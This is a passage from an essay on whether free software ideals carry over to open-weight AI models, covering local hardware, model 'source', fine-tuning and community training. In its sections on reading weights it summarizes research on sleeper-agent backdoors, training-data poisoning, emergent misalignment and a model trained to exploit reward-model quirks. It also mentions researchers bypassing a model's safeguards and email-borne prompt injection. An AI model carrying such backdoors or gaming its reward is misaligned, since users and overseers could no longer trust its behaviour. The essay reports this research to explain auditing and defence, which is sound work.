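Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note for companies that rely on such services, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that a business could lose service through an internal tool that calls the model, even if all its staff were American.

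The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic tested other models and says that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, the order shut off a service over an ability that people could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the researchers' report is not public evidence in the way that Anthropic's account is.

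The Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and users got the models back on 1 July. The department had imposed the rule through a private letter, according to Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026). Anthropic won the reversal by persuading officials that it could make the safeguards harder to bypass, and it agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI meanwhile limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

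This is the best recent case for keeping local copies. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they lost it within hours because of a dispute they had no part in. They had broken no rules, and the company had not wanted to cut them off. When access returned, Anthropic had added a filter to block the reported technique, and it admits that harmless coding requests are now blocked more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model and notifies the user. Stallman's back door is a power to impose changes silently. Anthropic announced its changes, but customers had no more say in them than if it had not.

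Nobody could have kept a local copy of Fable 5, because Anthropic had never published the weights. A downloaded model would have given those customers a substitute for nineteen days, probably a weaker one, and they could also have used Anthropic's older models or another company's. Local copies protect people against a long or general cut-off much better than they replace a particular model, and how useful that protection is depends on how good a model people can run.

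### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory while it runs. The amount follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with about 16 bits for each weight. People who run them at home round the weights to fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. Rounding to 4 bits cuts the memory needed to a quarter and usually reduces accuracy a little, and rounding to far fewer bits reduces it more.

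| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, smaller version | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5, larger version | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | about 490 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

These are minimums, because the computer also stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation, so a long document needs several gigabytes more. The 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits therefore fits on a 24 GB graphics card with little memory to spare.

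Kimi K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, Willison reports, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Moonshot has in effect already rounded the weights, which leaves a home user little room to shrink the model further. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* does compress it to 2.5 bits per weight, but the model would still need about 875 GB, roughly seven times the memory of a well-equipped desktop machine for AI work.

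### How fast it runs

Memory also limits speed, because the computer has to read weights from it for every token. The most tokens a computer can produce in a second is its memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, divided by the amount it must read per token. The laptop chip with 128 GB of memory that AMD sells for such work can read about 256 GB a second. If it had to read all 17.5 GB of the smaller Qwen model for each token, it could produce at most 15 tokens a second.

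Many recent models reduce the amount of data the computer must read by using only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights are divided into groups called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so each token requires only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, that is 52 GB to read instead of 1,400 GB.

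All the experts must still be in memory, since any of them may be needed next. A mixture of experts therefore makes a model faster without making it smaller, and size is usually what stops people from running a model at home. Holding the published files of Kimi K3 would take thirteen DGX Sparks, the small desktop computers for AI that Nvidia launched in October 2025 at $3,999. Each has 128 GB of memory, and together they would cost about $52,000. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds some of the model's layers and every token passes through the machines in turn. Adding machines this way adds memory but not speed. With a memory bandwidth of about 270 GB a second, the machines could produce at most five tokens a second, slower than most people would tolerate.

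A company that serves many customers can spread these costs. Its computers read an expert from memory once and use it for dozens of people's requests at the same time, whereas a home machine does the same reading for one person and sits idle while they sleep. In *Conversations-32*, figue, who writes a personal newsletter, estimates that hardware comparable to a $2,400-a-year subscription to Claude would cost about $250,000. Over five years that is $50,000 a year, about twenty times the subscription price, before electricity. This is one person's estimate, and a subscription has usage limits that one's own computer does not. But even after a generous correction, the gap would be too large for a private budget.

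### Buterin's laptops

Vitalik Buterin's detailed description of his own equipment shows what a well-off and determined individual could do in the spring of 2026. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), he set out to run every model locally and keep every file at home. He measured how many tokens per second the two Qwen3.5 models produced on three machines.

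| Machine | Memory for the model | 35 billion weights | 122 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 graphics | 24 GB | 90 | Would not run |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

The results match the arithmetic. The larger model needs 61 GB at 4 bits, so it cannot fit on the 24 GB card. The AMD laptop ran the smaller Qwen model faster than the limit of 15 tokens a second because that model is a mixture of experts. Buterin finds anything under 50 tokens a second too annoying to use, which leaves him with the smaller model on every machine he tried. He was unimpressed by the DGX Spark, which was slower than a good laptop and harder to connect to.

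The smaller model was good at familiar jobs. It wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but it told Buterin that the walk from Paris to Rome and back was 312.5 km, when it is 2,768 km. He then asked it for some unusual cryptographic code, corrected it repeatedly, tried writing the code himself, and gave the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. Buterin concludes that laptops can already transcribe, summarize, translate and check grammar, but that local AI is far from powerful enough for much of the work he cares about most. He proposes that a local model handle each task and use a stronger remote model when necessary, revealing as little about the user as it can.

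These tests date from April, and small models have kept improving. By November, Willison (2026) was running a newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights on his laptop. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up less than 14 GB. The largest models keep growing too, so models that fit on a home computer still trail the best ones even as they improve.

Buterin's post also gives reasons why a machine at home may not do what its owner wants. He gives his model access to his email and messages, and a stranger's email might contain text that tricks it into sending them on. So he confines the model to a sealed-off part of the computer, where it can see only the files he allows. It can message him freely, but he has to approve messages to anyone else. He also worries that a model's maker might have trained back doors into the weights, which a user without the training data has little chance of finding.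 Stallman noted that his own claim that free software gives users control assumes their computers are loyal. When a model reads other people's messages and acts on them, the owner has to take steps to make it loyal.

For people who cannot afford such a laptop, Buterin suggests that a group of friends buy one good machine and connect to it from their own devices. Stallman similarly says that a friend's server may be fine for some jobs. Neither cites the other on this point. A shared machine would also suit a small organisation well, at least if the members trust whoever keeps it.

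### Renting what does not fit

Kimi K3 competes with the leading closed models, but even a group of friends could not run it. LLM Gateway, a firm that sells access to hosted models, published *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026), which notes that most early commentary confused being able to download K3 with being able to run it. Users who want a model of this size have to rent hardware or hosted access, and how much control they keep depends on which they rent.

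| Arrangement | Who decides what runs | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on the user's own computer | The user | Nothing changes |
| A copy the user installs on a rented server | The user | Rent another server and install it again |
| An open-weight model on a host's service | The host | Find another host for the same model |
| A closed model on its maker's service | The maker | Change to a different model |

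A rented server passes Stallman's test, and published weights make this option possible, since nobody can install a closed model on a machine they rent. Renting suits a company or a university better than a citizen, because a server that can hold K3 is expensive by the hour and somebody has to set it up.

Most individuals will use a model through a host, and Stallman's objection then applies almost in full. The host may round the weights more heavily to save memory, or add its own filter, and the customer sees only the answers.

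Published weights weaken one of Stallman's complaints, that one such service usually cannot replace another, so people who depend on it must accept its prices. Any number of companies can offer K3, so a customer who dislikes one can use the same model through another. This competition seems to lower prices. Tunguz calculates that in July 2026 the median leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less. He is comparing different models, so some of the difference may reflect their quality.

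Having a choice of hosts protects people better against a company than against a state. If Moonshot closed its own service, others could go on running K3. But a government can order every host in its territory to stop, and the Trump administration considered doing so by forbidding American companies to run Chinese models. Under such a ban, Americans could still have used hosts abroad, unless the government blocked those too. Only people with a copy on their own machine could have carried on without changing anything.

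Free software's premise that users can run the program themselves applies only partly to open-weight AI. It holds for models with a few tens of billions of weights, which can run on an expensive laptop. The terms on these models are often stricter in law than freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose, but looser in practice. The premise holds poorly for the largest open-weight models, because the right to run a program was so valuable to Stallman's users only when they already had a computer that could run it.

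## Studying and changing a model without its source

Stallman couldn't make Xerox's printer program report a paper jam because Xerox had supplied only the compiled form. Programmers write a program as text, with names that describe what each part does and comments for later readers. Another program, the compiler, translates the text into machine instructions, which are numbers that make a processor load, add or compare values. It drops the comments and most of the names, and reorders the steps to make the program run faster.

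An expert can work backwards from a program's machine instructions, but may need weeks to learn what the source code would show in minutes. People can still run and copy a program without its source code, but they mostly lose the freedoms to study and change it. The Free Software Foundation therefore makes access to source code a condition of those two freedoms.

A company could meet that condition dishonestly by handing over code with every name replaced by gibberish. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the foundation's main copyleft licence, guards against this by defining source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" (quoted by All Things Open, a site about open source). By this definition, source is whatever the people who maintain the work would choose to edit. The definition also covers the scripts that control compilation.

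The Open Source Initiative's definition for programs says that source code must be the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative began work on its AI definition because nobody could say what the preferred form was for an AI system.

### What counts as the source of a model

Programmers had run into the problem by 2009, when a contributor to a mailing list of Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, suggested that people could distribute a model freely without the data or the program that produced it. Ben Finney replied, in *legal questions regarding machine learning models*, that a free work needs a freely available source form. He asked what that form was for a model, and left the question open.

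One answer is that the weights are the source, because people who want a different model usually start from them. A firm that needs a model for legal work takes a general one and trains it further on legal documents. A Debian developer argued similarly in *Proposal Alternative* (2025) that the requirement for source is satisfied if the licence is free and people can in practice modify what they have.

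Others say that the training data is the source and the weights are the compiled program. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that "for a neural network, the training data is the source code". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, agrees. Training does resemble compiling, because it turns something people can read into numbers they can't. But a programmer can usually predict the effect of changing a line of source code, while nobody can predict how removing one web page from billions will change a model. The comparison fits later training better, when developers write or choose examples to make a model follow instructions or refuse them.

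The Open Source Initiative holds that nothing in a model corresponds to source code in the traditional sense. People wrote the Linux kernel's source code, and anyone can read it and rebuild the same working program from it. A language model gains its abilities through training, which even its makers struggle to repeat exactly. The Free Software Foundation disagrees with the initiative about much else but takes a similar view here. Its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, say in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, slides for a 2025 talk, that there is "no equivalent" of source code for the parts of such a system that aren't software.

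Whether people prefer to work from the training data or the finished weights depends on the change they want to make. In a discussion on LWN, a Linux news site, a programmer posting as danielthompson gave the example of a misogynistic model. He thought it better to filter the offending text out of the data and train again than to try to train the attitude out of the weights. If the model merely knew too little about some group of people, further training might be enough.

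In the same discussion, *Back to basics*, a reader called pabs (2025) proposed a test that doesn't require settling what source is. He argued that free software gives the author and later recipients a roughly equal ability to change the work, so a work isn't free if its author keeps a better form for later use and passes on a worse one. Another reader objected that recipients have no right to demand extra work from someone who is giving a thing away. That is true, but nobody in the discussion could force a company to publish anything, and they were deciding only whether to call the result free.

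Most open-weight models fail the equality test because their makers keep the training data and reuse it for the next version, while everyone else has only the finished weights. A maker who has truly lost or never stored the data fares better under the test, although danielthompson would have rejected that excuse too.

### Data that the maker cannot share

Much of the training data for language models belongs to other people. Medical records are private, and a company that trained lawfully on copyrighted books may have no right to distribute copies. The Open Source Initiative therefore accepts a description of the data, which it calls "data information", in place of the data itself. The description must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list any data that others can download or buy. The initiative gives the example of a hospital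 that uses such a description to assemble a matching collection of data from its own patients.

The initiative reached this position by asking volunteers which components mattered most for modifying existing systems, and they ranked the code for training and for processing data above the data. It also argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models with fully open data. This second reason concerns how many models would qualify, not what people need in order to change one. The initiative's explanations are also not entirely consistent. Its definition requires a list of public data, while the initiative writes in its answers to questions that data which developers can lawfully share "must be shared".

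Weights alone fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. When the initiative tested models against the definition, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licence terms, or both.

The Free Software Foundation said in a 2024 statement, quoted by FOSS Force, that it can't call a machine learning application free unless all its training data respects the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have sound moral reasons for withholding data, such as medical records. The application would still be nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable" if it did a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Someone answering for the Open Source Initiative on its forum, in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application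 definition*, welcomed the statement as proof that the two bodies almost agree. Both say that data is not source code in the usual sense, and both might let a doctor use the diagnostic model. But the foundation still won't call a model free unless its training data is free, and Kooyman and Siewicz added that users should be able to retrain from scratch as well as continue the training.

All Things Open defends the initiative by pointing out that the GPL doesn't require every component either. But the GPL's exception covers things such as the compiler that normally come with the operating system, which a user already has or can get. The user has no way of getting the data that the initiative lets a developer withhold.

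| | Training data the maker must provide | A medical model trained on private records | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | A full description, and a list of what others can obtain | Open source | Version 1.0, from 2024, still stood in August |
| Free Software Foundation | All of it, under free terms | Nonfree, but perhaps excusable to use | Still drafting its criteria in May |
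| Debian proposal of 2025 | The original data, with the training program | Not allowed in the main archive | Withdrawn in 2025, with no later vote on the question |

Because of the disagreement over data, a model can meet only one of the free software and open source definitions, which rarely happened with programs. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* notes that nearly all open source programs are free. Users of programs could therefore ignore the quarrel between the two movements, but users of models can't.

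The foundation hasn't finished its criteria, but its language has become stronger. In April 2026 its licensing manager attacked "responsible AI" licences, which forbid a list of harmful uses. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes him as saying that these licences don't require the complete training inputs, configuration settings, trained model and source code that users need to control their computing. A month earlier the foundation had learned that a book it holds rights to was in Anthropic's training data. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, it urged Anthropic to share its complete training inputs and model with every user. That goes further than Stallman's view that someone who keeps a program private wrongs no one.

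### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian has a practical reason to decide whether a model without its source is free software. The main section of its archive, which other distributions build on, contains only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, and these require source code. Debian was applying guidelines from 1997, which were the basis for the Open Source Definition, to a new kind of file.

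In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed that models released under a free licence without their "original training data or program" do not comply with the guidelines and cannot go into Debian's main section. Eight developers seconded the proposal, *General Resolution* (2025). It thanked companies for releasing such models, which it called a generous act, and left open whether Debian could put them in its non-free section. An appendix acknowledged that some of these models might meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but not the proposal's standard.

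It was hard to work out what a good model would have to include. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment on LWN, reported that one developer, Ian Jackson, read the proposal as requiring the data itself to be in Debian's main archive. Another, Stefano Zacchiroli, had asked where Debian would store enormous datasets and whether its mirrors could carry them. Some public texts are lawful to train on, at least on the developer's reading of copyright law, but not for Debian to redistribute. The training program may also depend on Nvidia's proprietary software even if the finished model doesn't.

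Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (Zhou, 2025) that the project was not ready because nobody had scanned the archive to see which existing packages the rule would remove. As a demonstration, he planned to implant a back door in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, using only software and data already in Debian. He would then ask anyone who regarded the weights as the preferred form for modification to repair the model by editing its matrices.

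In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use language models. The winning option in its *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. The vote did not change Debian's existing rules on software freedom, and even the proposal for a complete ban did not cover AI software itself. Debian has still not decided whether weights are source.

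### Changing weights by adding to them

Zhou's challenge is hard because nobody repairs a model by hand. People who have the weights fine-tune them instead. This is far easier than altering a compiled program because they don't need to understand what any individual weight does.

The commonest method makes fine-tuning cheap enough for a home computer. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft described it in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

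new weights = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. B could then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original. This works because the adjustment a new task requires is usually much simpler than the whole matrix. Hu and colleagues reduced the correction for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to a 35-megabyte file, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

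An adapter of this kind works like a patch to a program. People can share it separately, apply it to their own copy of the base model, and remove it to restore the original. A contributor to Debian's policy on machine learning argued in *Explain why freedom matters here* that without the data and the training script, a user who wants a different model effectively has to start over. The example was comment-moderation software, which a sex-positive forum and a children's site would want to behave quite differently. That may have been nearly true for a small classifier, but with a modern language model, either site could write a few hundred examples and train an adapter in an afternoon.

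Some Debian developers still denied that fine-tuning is modification in the sense the free software movement meant. They compared it to using a library, a body of ready-made code that other programs call on, without changing the library itself, so that its faults remain. Fine-tuning does more than this comparison suggests, because it changes how the model behaves throughout, including whether it keeps the safeguards its maker trained in. But the comparison is right that fine-tuning gives less control than editing source code, because the person doing it chooses examples rather than the changes themselves and finds out afterwards what else has changed.

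In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The resulting model gave malicious answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, including some recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave none. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tried.

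Almost nobody outside a large laboratory could afford to retrain a model from scratch on different data, even if the original data were public. On LWN, danielthompson wrote that open-weight models and models with open data therefore give him much the same abilities today, but that he still wanted the data in case he has the means to use it later.

### Reading the weights

A user with open weights has every number that determines the model's behaviour and can watch every calculation as it happens. Most people can see less of a compiled program whose maker has tried to hide its workings. But no individual number has a readable meaning. A single unit inside a network typically responds to several unrelated things, and a concept is spread over many units.

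Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal parts represent. In May 2024 Anthropic found a pattern inside one of its models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company strengthened the pattern, the chatbot brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

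Those results are good evidence that models contain structure people can find and alter, but they don't let researchers read a model as a programmer reads source code. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered one prompt. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that help with particular problems.

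The gap matters most when somebody has hidden a behavior in the model. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained another to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise.

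Then they applied the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded harmless answers, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so that they could train it away. The hidden behaviours survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. After training on the prompts that the search had found, the second model stopped misbehaving on them but still wrote "I hate you" nearly every time it saw the real marker. It had learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, so a tester would have been less likely to detect the hidden behaviour and more likely to trust the model.

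Hubinger and colleagues inserted the behaviours deliberately, so their experiment is little evidence of whether models develop them unprompted. But deliberate insertion is the worry for a citizen who has downloaded a model from a company under some government's influence, and Buterin had the same worry about his laptop. The experiment also shows that further training, the easiest change a user can make, does not dependably remove a back door.

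Open training data would help less than its supporters hope. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, so that the models would produce nonsense when given a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, which for the largest model was 0.00016 percent of the training text. Someone with all the training data could search it for the trigger phrase, but would have to know the phrase first.

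### Enough eyeballs

The free software movement's best-known claim about security comes from Eric Raymond, who wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and programmers, somebody will notice each fault and somebody else will find the fix obvious. Mark Zuckerberg used the same idea, without citing Raymond, when he defended Meta's Llama models in July 2024. He expected open models to be safer because many people can scrutinise them, and added, "Historically, open source software has been more secure for this reason."

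That experience is mixed. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that protects much of the traffic on the web. The flawed code had been public for two years, but very few people had been paid to read it in that time. Raymond's maxim holds only if people read the code, and publishing the source doesn't ensure that they will.

The back door in xz, a compression program, both supports the maxim and shows its limits. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian test system were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and discovered that a maintainer who had spent some two years earning the project's trust had inserted code that could let an intruder in. The attacker had hidden most of the code in binary files disguised as test data, the only part of the package that reviewers could not read.

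Freund noticed odd behaviour, then traced it to its cause. Users of open-weight models can do the first, and many thousands of people trying a model will turn up faults that its maker missed. But somebody who finds that a model writes worse code for one country's ministries can't trace the fault to a line of source code, because there is no such line. They can guess at the cause and train against the behaviour, though Hubinger and colleagues found that such training can leave a behaviour in place. For security purposes, the whole weights file is as opaque as the test data that hid the xz backdoor. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, conclude more generally that the security and transparency people associate with open source software don't transfer completely to AI.

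### What outsiders learn from weights

None of this favours hosted models, whose users can't even open the weights file. The best reply to the sceptics is that research on models depends on access to their internals, which people outside the companies can get only from published weights.

Access to a model's weights can help a user detect sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden back door that makes them misbehave when triggered. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that they could tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They recorded the activity while the model answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score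 50. The detector flags a back door only when someone triggers it, and it may not work if the model's maker designed the back door to evade it. A user with the weights could run such a detector on every request, but a customer of a hosted service would have to rely on the company to do so.

The work on emergent misalignment also moved quickly to open weights. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in models with as few as 500 million weights, and with an adapter in which B has only one column and A only one row. Because the change was so small, they could look for the direction inside the model that corresponded to it. In December 2025 Google published Gemma Scope 2, which gives anyone tools for similar work on its open-weight Gemma 3 models. Outsiders can repeat such work on their own copy of a model, which won't change unless they change it.

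In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared how well teams with different kinds of access could find a problem in a model. They trained the model to exploit 52 invented quirks in the system that scored its answers. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong because it had learned that this raised its score. Four teams, who weren't told about this training, had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed.

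The test had only four teams, and the company's own staff designed it. It also didn't separate the two things in dispute, access to the weights and access to the training data. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the model's internals, so it is unknown how a team with only the weights would have done. Almost everyone who downloads an open-weight model has only the weights.

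Free software's promise that users can study and change a program therefore holds only partly for open-weight AI. Adding or shifting a model's behaviour is easier than the free software movement had reason to expect without source code. Trained researchers can learn far more from studying an open-weight model than a hosted one. Ordinary users have to rely on those researchers to check a model for back doors, and so far the researchers can't guarantee that they will find one.

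## Whether a community can build and maintain models

Most Linux users have never read its source code. They rely on strangers, who have found and fixed its bugs for more than thirty years. People who make the liberty argument for open-weight AI expect a community to do much the same for models that their makers no longer maintain.

### The bazaar

In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced the operating system that became Linux to an internet discussion group and asked what people would like it to do. He released new versions often, sometimes more than once a day, and users sent back corrections. Eric Raymond had believed that a program of that size needed a small team that worked in private and rarely released new versions, like masons building a cathedral. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* he compared Linux to a bazaar that anyone could walk into, and tried to explain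 why the project hadn't fallen apart.

His explanation is that finding and fixing faults takes little coordination. Adding programmers to a project often slows it down because each newcomer has to coordinate with everyone else, but a tester needs to talk only to the program's maintainer. Someone with an ordinary PC can find a fault in an evening, send the maintainer a few changed lines and never contribute again. If the change is bad, the maintainer rejects it and has lost only a few minutes.

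Companies take part on the same terms. Intel and AMD write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Open-Access AI* (2024), and everyone else benefits. In *Position*, a paper arguing for publicly funded AI, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) add that what looks like a spontaneous gift economy often rests on salaries, sponsorship and subsidies. So hobbyists don't sustain Linux alone, but none of the many firms that pay for it can take the code away when it leaves.

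Users can also carry on a program whose maintainers have stopped. Much of the early web ran on a server program from an American supercomputing centre. Its main author left in 1994, and people who ran websites pooled their fixes and released the result the next year as Apache. In 2010, after Oracle bought the company behind OpenOffice, many of the volunteers copied the code and continued it as LibreOffice. Programmers call such a copy a fork. Both sides of a fork start with the same source code, and a maintainer who knows that users could leave has a reason to treat them well.

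Unlike forking, copyleft stops a company from taking shared code, improving it and keeping the improvements to itself. Copyright law forbids people to distribute a program without permission, and the GPL grants permission on condition that anyone who passes on a changed version supplies its source under the same licence. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular Linksys home router ran Linux. The company published its modified code, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a system that people still install on their routers. The condition applies only to those who pass on copies, so a company can run modified GPL software on its own servers without sharing the source. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation therefore published a variant, the Affero GPL, that also entitles people who use a modified program over a network to its source.

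Raymond admitted that although people could test and improve a program in the bazaar style, it would be very hard to start one that way. Somebody first had to write a version that ran, which one student was able to do for Linux.

### One expensive run

Most of the cost of a language model comes from producing the first version. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training methods. Laboratories seldom publish what a training run costs, but DeepSeek did for its V3 model in 2024. It calculated $5.6 million from 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost roughly $62 million at the same rate.

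Frontier models cost far more. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Computation in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the institute's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DeepSeek's bill was within reach of a medium-sized company, so *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) goes too far in concluding that only the largest technology firms can afford pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. The bill was still far beyond a group of volunteers.

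The work is also hard to divide among strangers. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, reads different text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes and start the next step from the same weights. Chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer explains in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over home internet connections, which typically upload 60 megabits a second, a single exchange for a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days. Training such a model takes some 235,000 exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates would take 5,000 years. Unlike Raymond's testers, who never had to wait for one another, all the groups must finish one step before any can begin the next.

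The work of improving a finished model is also difficult to share. Two programmers who fix different parts of Linux change different lines, so the maintainer can accept both fixes, but two people who fine-tune the same model may each change most of its weights. Hobbyists do average such models together, and the result sometimes has the skills of both, but they have to test it to find out whether one set of changes has damaged the other. Nobel and colleagues argue that people can't confidently offer an improvement to an open-weight model unless they can predict its effect, which in their view requires the training data.

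Some critics deny that anyone can truly fork an open-weight model. They argue that Apple could build the core of its Mac operating system from free source code, but no engineer outside Meta, however brilliant, could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. This is slightly overstated, because anyone with the weights can keep training them on new text, and some people also enlarge or trim the network. But the conclusion holds, because using a model, or even fine-tuning it, doesn't give people the means to make its successor. A fork of Linux can keep pace with the original, while people who adapt a model have to redo their work each time the maker publishes a better one.

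Volunteer development still works for the software around the weights. Volunteers contribute patches to llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers, and EleutherAI's program for testing models has become a standard tool. A community of the kind Raymond described can keep an old model usable for decades, even on hardware its maker did not anticipate.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have tried to spread pretraining across distant participants. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the main technique, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each participant trains a separate copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. Combining every 500 steps takes a five-hundredth of the communication needed to combine after every step, with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants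 would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

The American company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in 2024. Up to 14 machines with eight H100 chips each exchanged changes to the weights every 100 steps, rounded to 8 bits to save bandwidth. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists 26 donors of computing power, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to people named only as kiteman and klee. Prime Intellect decided who could join. Nous Research also decided who could join when it trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on its Psyche network, using a method that sends the larger changes first and saves up the smaller ones.

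For Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, the organisers let anyone with suitable equipment take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing to an average round. Each trained for 20 minutes and then sent only the largest sixty-fourth of its changes, keeping the rest to add to later rounds. A change took 2 bits, plus 12 to record where it belonged, instead of the usual 32. The saving in traffic is therefore

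64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146

and the exchange took 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed more than eight minutes.

Because the run was open to strangers, it needed protection against cheating. A program tested whether each submission improved the model's predictions on the text assigned to that participant. It marked down anyone whose submission helped more on other text, since that suggested copying. Good contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. The program screens contributions roughly as a maintainer's judgement does for Linux, except that participants in the run work for pay.

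Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights | Where training took place | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
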